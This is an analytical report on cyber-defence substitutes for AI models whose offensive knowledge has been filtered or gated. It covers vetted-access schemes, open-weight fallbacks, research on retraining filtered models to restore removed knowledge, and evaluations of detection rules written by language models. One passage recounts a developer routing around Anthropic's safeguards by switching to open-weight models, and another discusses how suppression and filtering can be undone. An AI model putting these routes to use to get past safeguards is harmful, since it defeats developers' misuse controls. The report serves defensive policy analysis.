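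Penetration testers have more trouble getting access. A tester who works alone can't apply for either company's offensive tier, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. Anthropic accepts testing firms with a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a CVE. A small firm with neither must show evidence of recent work, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and have been registered for at least a year, so a competent new firm could fail to qualify.

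Large firms may have too many users for Red Team Access, which allows 75. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator of the organization counts toward that limit. If the organization exceeds it, all of its workspaces lose access until it removes someone.

Some legitimate work is not allowed at any tier. Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic, even for its most trusted users. A tester checking whether the hospital's website would survive one will need another tool. Both companies also warn that approved users may still get refusals on permitted work.

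### Whether access arrives in time

A responder who applies after discovering an intruder will probably be too late. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was inside the network for about two and a half days, and Anthropic's target for Defense Access is two days. After approval, an administrator on many business accounts still has to assign the access to the right people before anyone can use it. Organizations that reach Anthropic's Mythos models through a cloud provider wait about five more business days.

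OpenAI doesn't promise access by a particular date. Individuals also need a physical security key, which they may have to order, and they must verify their identity. In August, OpenAI told applicants it offered no retries or appeals if verification failed. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

Responders who work for outside clients wait even longer for access. Anthropic's normal approval covers only an organization's own systems, so a consultancy that responds to other companies' incidents must then apply separately for that service. Anthropic aims to decide on this second application within about a week. If Anthropic meets its targets, an incident response firm would wait about nine days in total and a penetration testing firm about three weeks. The firm may show the client only finished work that its staff have reviewed. This suits a penetration test report but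 could be awkward during an incident, when the client's engineers want to see the evidence as it emerges.

OpenAI lets approved teams test systems they don't own if the owner has explicitly authorized it. Under the normal scheme, these teams can't give customers access to the model or build it into a product. Security vendors can apply to a separate partner programme, which, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, lets them use an OpenAI model in services they provide to customers. A small company might benefit from vetted access without applying for it, by hiring a vendor that has it.

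A planned penetration test can usually wait a few weeks, so advance approval solves most of the timing problem for established firms. Approval helps an incident responder only if their employer applied before the break-in. Companies already sign contracts with incident response firms ahead of time for the same reason, and they could arrange model access in advance too.

Approved users can also lose access, so an analyst who depends on OpenAI's or Anthropic's scheme needs a fallback. In August, OpenAI removed Blue access from accounts affected by a technical error in its verification process. It apologized for the error, and the account owners had to verify again. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

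### Running an open-weight model in-house

A model running on the team's own machines is the most obvious fallback. Once the team has downloaded it, the developer can't withdraw it, and nobody has to approve the team's requests. The model may still have been trained to refuse some requests, but the team can retrain it or choose one that refuses less.

Keeping data on one's own machines also protects privacy. The hospital's logs may contain patient records, and evidence from an intrusion often includes working passwords. Anthropic normally requires everyone in its vetted access scheme to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI's approval doesn't exempt organizations from data retention either, though they can arrange an exemption separately. Hugging Face avoided sharing such data by keeping the evidence on its own machines.

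The disadvantages are mostly practical. A model with 700 billion parameters would take up about 1,400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 350 gigabytes if the team compressed it to half a byte each. Running it would take several data-centre processors, which would sit idle between incidents unless the team found other work for them. Renting processors from a cloud company is cheaper for occasional use but less private.

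Someone also has to maintain the system. The team should test the model on records from past incidents, connect it to its log search, and isolate it so that an agent handling live malware can't reach anything important. Vetted access requires less of this work, although OpenAI also advises its cyber customers to isolate the model and monitor its actions. A company with one IT administrator probably can't do this work in-house and would be better off hiring a vendor.

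Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, by six to twelve months according to estimates that O'Brien and colleagues cited in 2025. The gap may not matter much for decoding logs, since GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face. It matters more for exploit work, where Kimi K3 is weak.

The biggest long-term risk may be a shortage of suitable models, because only a few developers release open-weight models large enough to be useful here. When Moonshot cut cyber data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, defenders could keep using K3, but they would miss later improvements in reasoning and programming. If other developers made similar choices, a security team would have to pick between an older model with knowledge of attacks and a newer one without it. The team could give the older model recent facts through a threat feed, but couldn't easily improve its reasoning.

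### If the base models were filtered

All of these substitutes rely on general models that learned about attacks in their original training. Cisco built Foundation-Sec, for example, by training Llama 3.1-8B on another 5.1 billion tokens. On four-option threat intelligence questions, Llama already scored 37 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and Cisco's training added about 4 more. Roughly nine-tenths of Foundation-Sec's performance above chance therefore came from the general model. A general model trained on filtered data would retain some of that performance, because many of the questions concern defensive standards and regulations, but the specialist's maker would have much more to teach it.

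OpenAI's cyber models also depend on its general models. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the latest cyber model is a version of one of them, Astra, so filtering offensive cyber knowledge out of Astra would also weaken the cyber version.

Makers of specialist models also use general models to prepare training material. Yu and colleagues used four, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rewrite badly formatted web pages as textbooks and blog posts. They used GPT-4o to answer practice tasks, such as explaining a suspicious command, and o1-preview to produce worked solutions. A filtered model would do these tasks less well, and a restricted one might refuse them. Checking the answers helps only if the model gets enough of them right. When they asked o1-preview to identify the ATT&CK techniques in 60 descriptions of attacks, they could keep only two of its solutions.

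O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back into their filtered biology models by retraining them on up to about 300 million tokens, and the models resisted. The researchers didn't test larger amounts, so the limit is unknown. The 300 million tokens came from using one set of documents, about 150 million tokens long, twice. O'Brien and colleagues call 300 million "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, and Foundation-Sec's corpus is about 17 times as large.

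Computing power would be a minor obstacle for a model of this size. Each retraining run took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. At the same speed, 5.1 billion tokens would take about 12 days. A security company or a well-organized criminal group could easily afford that. For a model a hundred times larger, the cost would be a serious consideration for both.

It is less clear how good the resulting model would be. Continued pretraining works well when it adds detail to subjects the model's earlier training covered, as it did for Foundation-Sec. A filtered model would be learning some of these subjects for the first time, from a corpus tiny compared with its original training data, so it might learn the facts but apply them poorly.

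A new technique could make the job harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) removed the most medical 20% of the text from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one "suppression" step in the opposite direction, using some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens, and one with suppression needed 2.09 million, over 20 times as many. The gap was only about threefold in the smallest model and grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is still very little text, since Foundation-Sec's corpus is more than 2,000 times larger.

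A filtered model in this experiment caught up after 100,000 tokens, while those in the biology experiment were still behind after 300 million. The results probably differ mainly because the researchers measured different things. A model can get much better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, before it has learned many facts. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested whether their models could answer questions. The two measures also differ within Glarou and Jaggi's results. Their largest suppressed model was still behind the model that was only filtered on medical questions after about eight times the retraining it needed to catch up on text prediction.

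The maker of a specialist model needs it to answer correctly, so the biology result is the better basis for estimating the maker's costs. If suppression has a similar effect on question answering in large models, restoring the knowledge could be expensive even for a big security company, but nobody has tested this.

Until then, specialist makers could avoid the problem by starting from unfiltered models that are already public, such as Llama 3.1, which will remain available even if Meta changes its policy. The big AI companies could keep an unfiltered version for themselves and their vetted customers, or use a removable security module like the one Roland and colleagues tested. Independent makers would have the hardest time because they depend on what others choose to release. They could keep building on old models, buy access from a company that may also be their competitor, or pay to restore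 the knowledge themselves.

### Why biology and medicine may be poor guides

Offensive cyber knowledge is probably easier to restore to a filtered model than hazardous biology, partly because the text is much easier to find. O'Brien and colleagues argue that collecting good material could be the main obstacle for someone retraining a filtered model, and note that the biology, chemistry and cyber test sets they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make. Trend Micro gives away its Primus cybersecurity datasets, and hundreds of new vulnerability records appear every day.

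Practice is also easier in cybersecurity than in biology. A model can write an exploit and test it on a machine within minutes, while a biology experiment needs a laboratory and may take weeks. The developer of a specialist model could therefore train a filtered model partly by letting it attempt thousands of exploits and rewarding the successes. The model would have to succeed occasionally to learn this way, and it is unknown how often a filtered model would.

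The overlap with programming should also help, because a filtered model that already understands how a program uses memory has less to learn about exploits than one that can't program. Medicine overlaps with biology in a similar way, and the models in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment kept most of their knowledge of biology. But knowledge of code may help more, because a model may be able to use it to work out how a program fails, while it can't work out which drug treats a disease from biology alone.

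Suppression could do more damage in cybersecurity than in medicine because hacking and programming share so many terms. If a filter mistakes a harmless guide for a hacking tutorial, the model only misses one useful document. If the developer also uses the guide for suppression, training makes the model worse at predicting it. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge this danger but didn't vary the quality of their classifier to measure it.

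Judgment about real intrusions may be harder to restore than either facts or exploit skills, because organizations rarely publish the logs behind their reports. With their customers' permission, security companies such as Cisco and Trend Micro could train models on evidence from incidents they have investigated. A criminal group would find that evidence much harder to get.

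## Which defensive tasks the substitutes serve poorly

The substitutes are weakest when a task needs evidence or experience that nobody has published. This affects even routine tasks such as writing a detection rule for a newly reported attack, because the report doesn't describe the network where the rule has to work.

### From a short report to a working rule

On 3 December 2025, researchers disclosed React2Shell, a flaw in popular software for building websites that lets an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *RuleAutoPilot* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) says that no attacks had yet been reported, but that intruders were active on vulnerable machines within five days. Defenders needed a rule to detect the intruders.

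A detection rule that copies an indicator from a report, such as a domain name, causes few false alarms but soon stops working. A rule that describes behaviour lasts longer but is harder to write. One public rule raises an alarm when a computer inside the network opens at least 70 connections of a certain kind within a minute. Its author had to decide that an uncompromised computer wouldn't open that many in that time. Threat reports rarely contain such a threshold, and the right one may differ between a bank and a university.

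Published detection rules cover only some attacks. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count that found rules in the Sigma format for only 60 of 193 ATT&CK patterns. A company's existing rules also need upkeep. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports on research that found 47% of 14,652 detections needed fixing.

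Amazon Web Services tried to automate the writing of rules that recognize malicious web requests. Garg, Hager and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RuleForge* that in 2025 the National Vulnerability Database published over 15 times as many high-severity flaws as one of the company's teams could write rules for by hand. In their system, a language model writes the rules, normally from a free vulnerability scanner's templates, which include examples of the attack request.

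When the researchers replaced the templates with plain descriptions of ten flaws, mostly from the database, the system wrote eight rules, and human reviewers judged four usable. The usual reason for rejecting a rule was that no check on web requests could have stopped the attack. Ten cases are too few for a reliable success rate, but they suggest that the example request matters a great deal, and most flaws don't have a template.

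Rules written from descriptions also tend to be too broad. In *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026), ten security practitioners and academics judged network rules that DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open-weight model, wrote from descriptions of the flaws, a map of the network and, where available, sample exploits. The reviewers accepted 37.5% of the rules. They complained mainly that the rules were too general and would cause false alarms. One rule checked for file-sharing traffic although its label described an attack on remote logins. One reviewer said an engineer would have to research the vulnerability from scratch before starting to fix the rule, so the draft would save little work.

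A model that writes a detection rule from a single example can make the rule too narrow, so that it misses other attacks of the same kind. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) compared rules written by the email security company Sublime Security's AI system, which was given one malicious email for each of 11 kinds of attack, with rules written by the company's experts. The results add up to 740 correct detections and 16 false alarms for the AI's rules, against 3,345 and 66 for the experts' rules. The researchers note that the comparison is uneven because the experts had studied a broad collection of attacks. Model-written rules can also fail to detect anything malicious. In *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025), 65 of RuleLLM's 452 YARA rules matched no malicious package.

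Writing a good detection rule requires several variants of the attack, to show what the attacker changes, and a record of normal activity on the network. Public sources supply some variants but not the record. Missing offensive knowledge probably doesn't explain most mistakes in these rules, just as it probably doesn't explain most of the trouble models had interpreting attack evidence in Vasan and colleagues' experiment.

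In *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft researchers tested AI agents on the whole process of reading threat reports, searching logs from re-enacted attacks, and writing and testing detection rules. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1. The average across all models was 0.585 for attacks on Linux machines but only 0.282 for attacks on cloud services, where agents had to connect records from several sources. Newer models probably score higher.

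The researchers also took the threat reports away from five of the models. Overall scores fell by 0.08 to 0.15, but much of the drop was automatic, because an eighth of the marks were for choosing and explaining a relevant report. Detection quality fell by only 0.01 to 0.07. The reports may have added little because these models already knew about attacks, or because the task instructions still described the behaviour to look for. A filtered model might gain more from the reports, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

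### Attacks that nobody has described

When an attack has no public record, defenders have no report to turn into a rule. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues' system combines threat reports with ATT&CK, the National Vulnerability Database and existing rules, so it is close to an automated version of the published substitutes. Its scope excludes new attacks that no document describes.

Defenders can instead build detection rules from recorded malicious traffic. RuleAutoPilot takes a recording of a malicious program's network traffic and removes anything that resembles the traffic of 981 harmless programs. A language model writes rules from what remains. The system then tests each rule on the malicious traffic and on harmless traffic, and returns rules that fail to the model for up to three repairs.

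Ur Rehman and colleagues compared it with general-purpose coding agents on 200 recordings. They used F1 to score how closely each system's alerts matched those of expert-written public rules, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| System | Model | Agreement with expert rules | Traffic flagged, compared with expert rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleAutoPilot | Claude Opus 5 | 0.656 | 1.5 times as much |
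| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 0.623 | 11 times as much |
| RuleAutoPilot | gpt-oss-120b | 0.524 | 1.2 times as much |
| OpenClaw | gpt-oss-120b | 0.416 | 2.1 times as much |

Claude Code found nearly all the relevant traffic, but its rules could have overwhelmed a team with false alarms. The researchers conclude that the system around the model matters more than the model, which seems right for false alarms. For agreement with the experts, however, the model made more difference. Giving RuleAutoPilot the stronger model added 0.13, while replacing the coding agent with RuleAutoPilot added 0.11 with gpt-oss-120b and only 0.03 with Opus 5. Good testing tools should help a team with a filtered model, but they can make up for only part of the model's weakness.

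RuleAutoPilot scored 0.533 on recordings of malware that appeared after gpt-oss-120b's training data ended, against 0.539 on the full set of 1,296 recordings. This is the most encouraging result for filtered models, because it suggests that a model can write a rule for a particular piece of malware that its training data didn't cover. However, gpt-oss-120b's training data presumably still covered how malware usually communicates, which a filtered model's might not.

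The test was easier than a truly new attack in two respects. Every recording triggered at least one public rule written by experts, so the malware may have been new to the model but was already detectable. The researchers also knew that each recording contained malware, whereas a responder may have only a suspicion and weeks of ordinary traffic.

Some evidence also can't be interpreted without a record of earlier attacks. Some expert rules match a fingerprint of how a program sets up an encrypted connection. The fingerprint is a hash, so neither a person nor a model can tell from it alone whether a new one belongs to an attacker. RuleAutoPilot scored zero on 306 recordings, partly for this reason. A model with offensive cyber knowledge wouldn't solve this problem, but a threat feed would if somebody had already reported the fingerprint.

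### Industrial control systems

Industrial control systems run physical equipment such as pumps, power lines and factory machinery, and similar controls run supermarket freezers. A developer's blog post, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), links to an Estonian news report about hackers who raised a supermarket freezer's temperature to 50°C. A command to change a temperature can look the same whether an engineer or an intruder sends it. To write a rule that tells the two apart, the defender needs to know which temperatures make sense for that freezer and who normally changes the settings, local details that ATT&CK's industrial section can't contain.

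Testing tools also work less well on industrial equipment. A vulnerability scan can crash an old controller, and a penetration tester can't safely try an exploit on a water plant that is supplying a town. The tester needs spare equipment or a realistic simulation, which may be expensive. An ordinary Windows sandbox has no pumps or centrifuges for malware to attack. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, began its sabotage only when it found particular industrial equipment, so such a sandbox could have shown it spreading without revealing its purpose.

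Some research has tested models on this work, but it leaves out the hardest parts. Ur Rehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Moreno and colleagues in which models wrote detection rules from recordings of staged industrial attacks. Moreno's team had already used the attacker's address to pick out the suspicious traffic, and they checked only whether the rules had valid syntax. A rule with valid syntax may still miss the attack or raise an alarm every time an engineer adjusts a valve.

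A filtered model could help read an industrial controller's manual or explain its program. But if it didn't know how attackers misuse valid commands, it might describe a dangerous change as routine maintenance. An engineer who knows the plant would be a better check on that answer than another threat catalogue.

### Teams without specialists

A small firm can download much of the same public material as a bank but lacks the bank's staff to interpret it. AI-written rules don't remove the need for those people. Even Amazon limited the number of flaws it gave RuleForge so that the system wouldn't overwhelm the engineers who reviewed its rules.

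Di Filippo and colleagues found that less experienced reviewers had more trouble spotting faults in rules for complicated networks. The four most experienced participants rejected 11 of the 16 rules they judged, while the other six rejected about 14 of 24, judging by the published percentages. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The reviewers' comments are stronger evidence, because the experienced reviewers identified specific technical errors, such as a rule that looked for one kind of traffic on a channel that carries another.

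Running a very small model on an ordinary office computer probably won't solve the problem either. Di Filippo and colleagues tested 27 models, and those with 4 billion parameters or fewer produced no valid rules. Larger models often did, but someone still had to judge whether the rules were good.

Written advice from specialists can help somewhat. Chakraborty and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini a guide with rule templates and tips on searching logs. Its score rose from 0.371 to 0.432, which closed a third of the gap to the full GPT-5. It became twice as good at identifying ATT&CK techniques, and its detections improved a little. It was no more likely to run several successful searches, which the researchers interpret as a limit of the model's ability rather than its knowledge. Still, thousands of small firms, including those with filtered models, could use a guide that specialists write once.

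A capable model's safeguards may block a lone developer's defensive work. In November 2026, techtipsy, a product engineer, described asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a project. The tool found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. The developer objected to the terms of vetted access, including the wait, the identity check and the rules on data retention. They turned to open-weight models hosted in the European Union, such as GLM 5.3, which demonstrated the flaw, helped fix it and checked that the fix worked.

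This is one angry person's account, and it doesn't include the exact request that triggered the block. It also describes a refusal rather than a lack of knowledge, since Claude knew enough to find the flaw. A filtered model without those safeguards might have been more useful here, because fixing a simple oversight is mostly programming. But techtipsy also wanted to know whether published exploit code could be adapted to attack their services, and a filtered model would probably be worse at that.

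### One intrusion, step by step

The two IT administrators at a hypothetical dairy have every non-AI substitute, but no security specialist and no AI model that knows about attacks. On Monday morning, they notice that their file server sent a large amount of data to a cloud storage service overnight.

They start with the remote-support program on the server. They quickly find its version, search the vulnerability databases, and learn that it has a known flaw. Deciding whether somebody used the flaw is slower because they have to interpret the program's log, which contains hundreds of connections. The public description of the flaw is two sentences long and doesn't explain what an attack would look like in the log.

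The administrators also find an unfamiliar program on the server. Looking up its hash is also quick, but no database has a match. They run the program in a sandbox, where it lists the other running programs and exits. Such a short run is hard to interpret. A decompiler gives them readable code, but neither of them can tell what it is for.

ATT&CK is more useful for the next lookup, listing the ways an intruder could keep access to the server. Checking them all is slow but straightforward. The administrators find a scheduled task whose name suggests a backup. They need to know whether their own backup software created it, and they could find out by calling the software's maker, which requires no knowledge of hacking.

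If the maker doesn't recognize the task, the administrators need to search the dairy's other computers for signs of the same intruder, which is a construction task. A search for the exact task name finds nothing, while a search for any recently created task returns every computer that has just had an update. They need something in between, but they don't know which details this intruder would change from one machine to the next, so they have to work by trial and error.

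Finally, the defenders install the fixed version of the remote-support program and want proof that the intruder can't return through it. They would have to build that test themselves, because no exploit for this flaw has been published. A scanner can confirm the new version number, but it can't show whether the intruder has another way in.

The administrators can make up for some of what they don't know by being cautious. They can wipe the server, change every password and remove the remote-support program. This costs the dairy more than a precise cleanup would, and may well cost more than hiring an incident response firm. It also fails if the intruder is on another computer that nobody has checked.

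A filtered model could speed up the routine parts by summarizing logs, explaining the decompiled code line by line and turning the administrators' ideas into searches. It would help less with deciding which connection was suspicious or predicting what the intruder would change. If the dairy instead had a knowledgeable model that refused to help, an open-weight model or access approved in advance might let the work resume.

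### The tasks compared

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the available evidence, not measurements. They assume that the team's general model lacks offensive knowledge and that the team can access the substitute in time.

| Job | Task | Best substitute | How well it serves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware analyst | Recognize known malware | Hash databases and YARA rules | Well | New or altered files |
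| Malware analyst | Record what a new file does | Sandbox runs on several machines | Fairly well | Behaviour that the runs don't trigger |
| Malware analyst | Explain the purpose of new malware | Decompiler with a knowledgeable model | Fairly well with the model, poorly without it | A reader who understands attackers' aims |
| Incident responder | Check for known ways of keeping access | ATT&CK and the company's own logs | Well if the logs exist | Knowledge of what is normal on these machines |
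| Incident responder | Write a rule for a newly reported attack | Existing rules, tested on the company's own traffic | Partly | Variants of the attack and records of normal activity |
| Incident responder | Reconstruct an attack with no public record | Knowledgeable model, arranged in advance | Partly with the model, poorly without it | Judgement about which events matter |
| Incident responder | Recognize misuse of industrial equipment | Engineers who know the plant, with ATT&CK's industrial section | Partly | Public examples and realistic test systems |
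| Penetration tester | Find known flaws in common software | Vulnerability scanner | Well | Flaws with incomplete records |
| Penetration tester | Prove that a known flaw is exploitable | Reviewed exploit collection | Well if it contains a suitable exploit | Help with adapting code to unusual systems |
| Penetration tester | Combine flaws in custom software into an attack | Vetted access to a capable model | Fairly well for approved firms, poorly for others | Skill at building exploits, and access for people who work alone |
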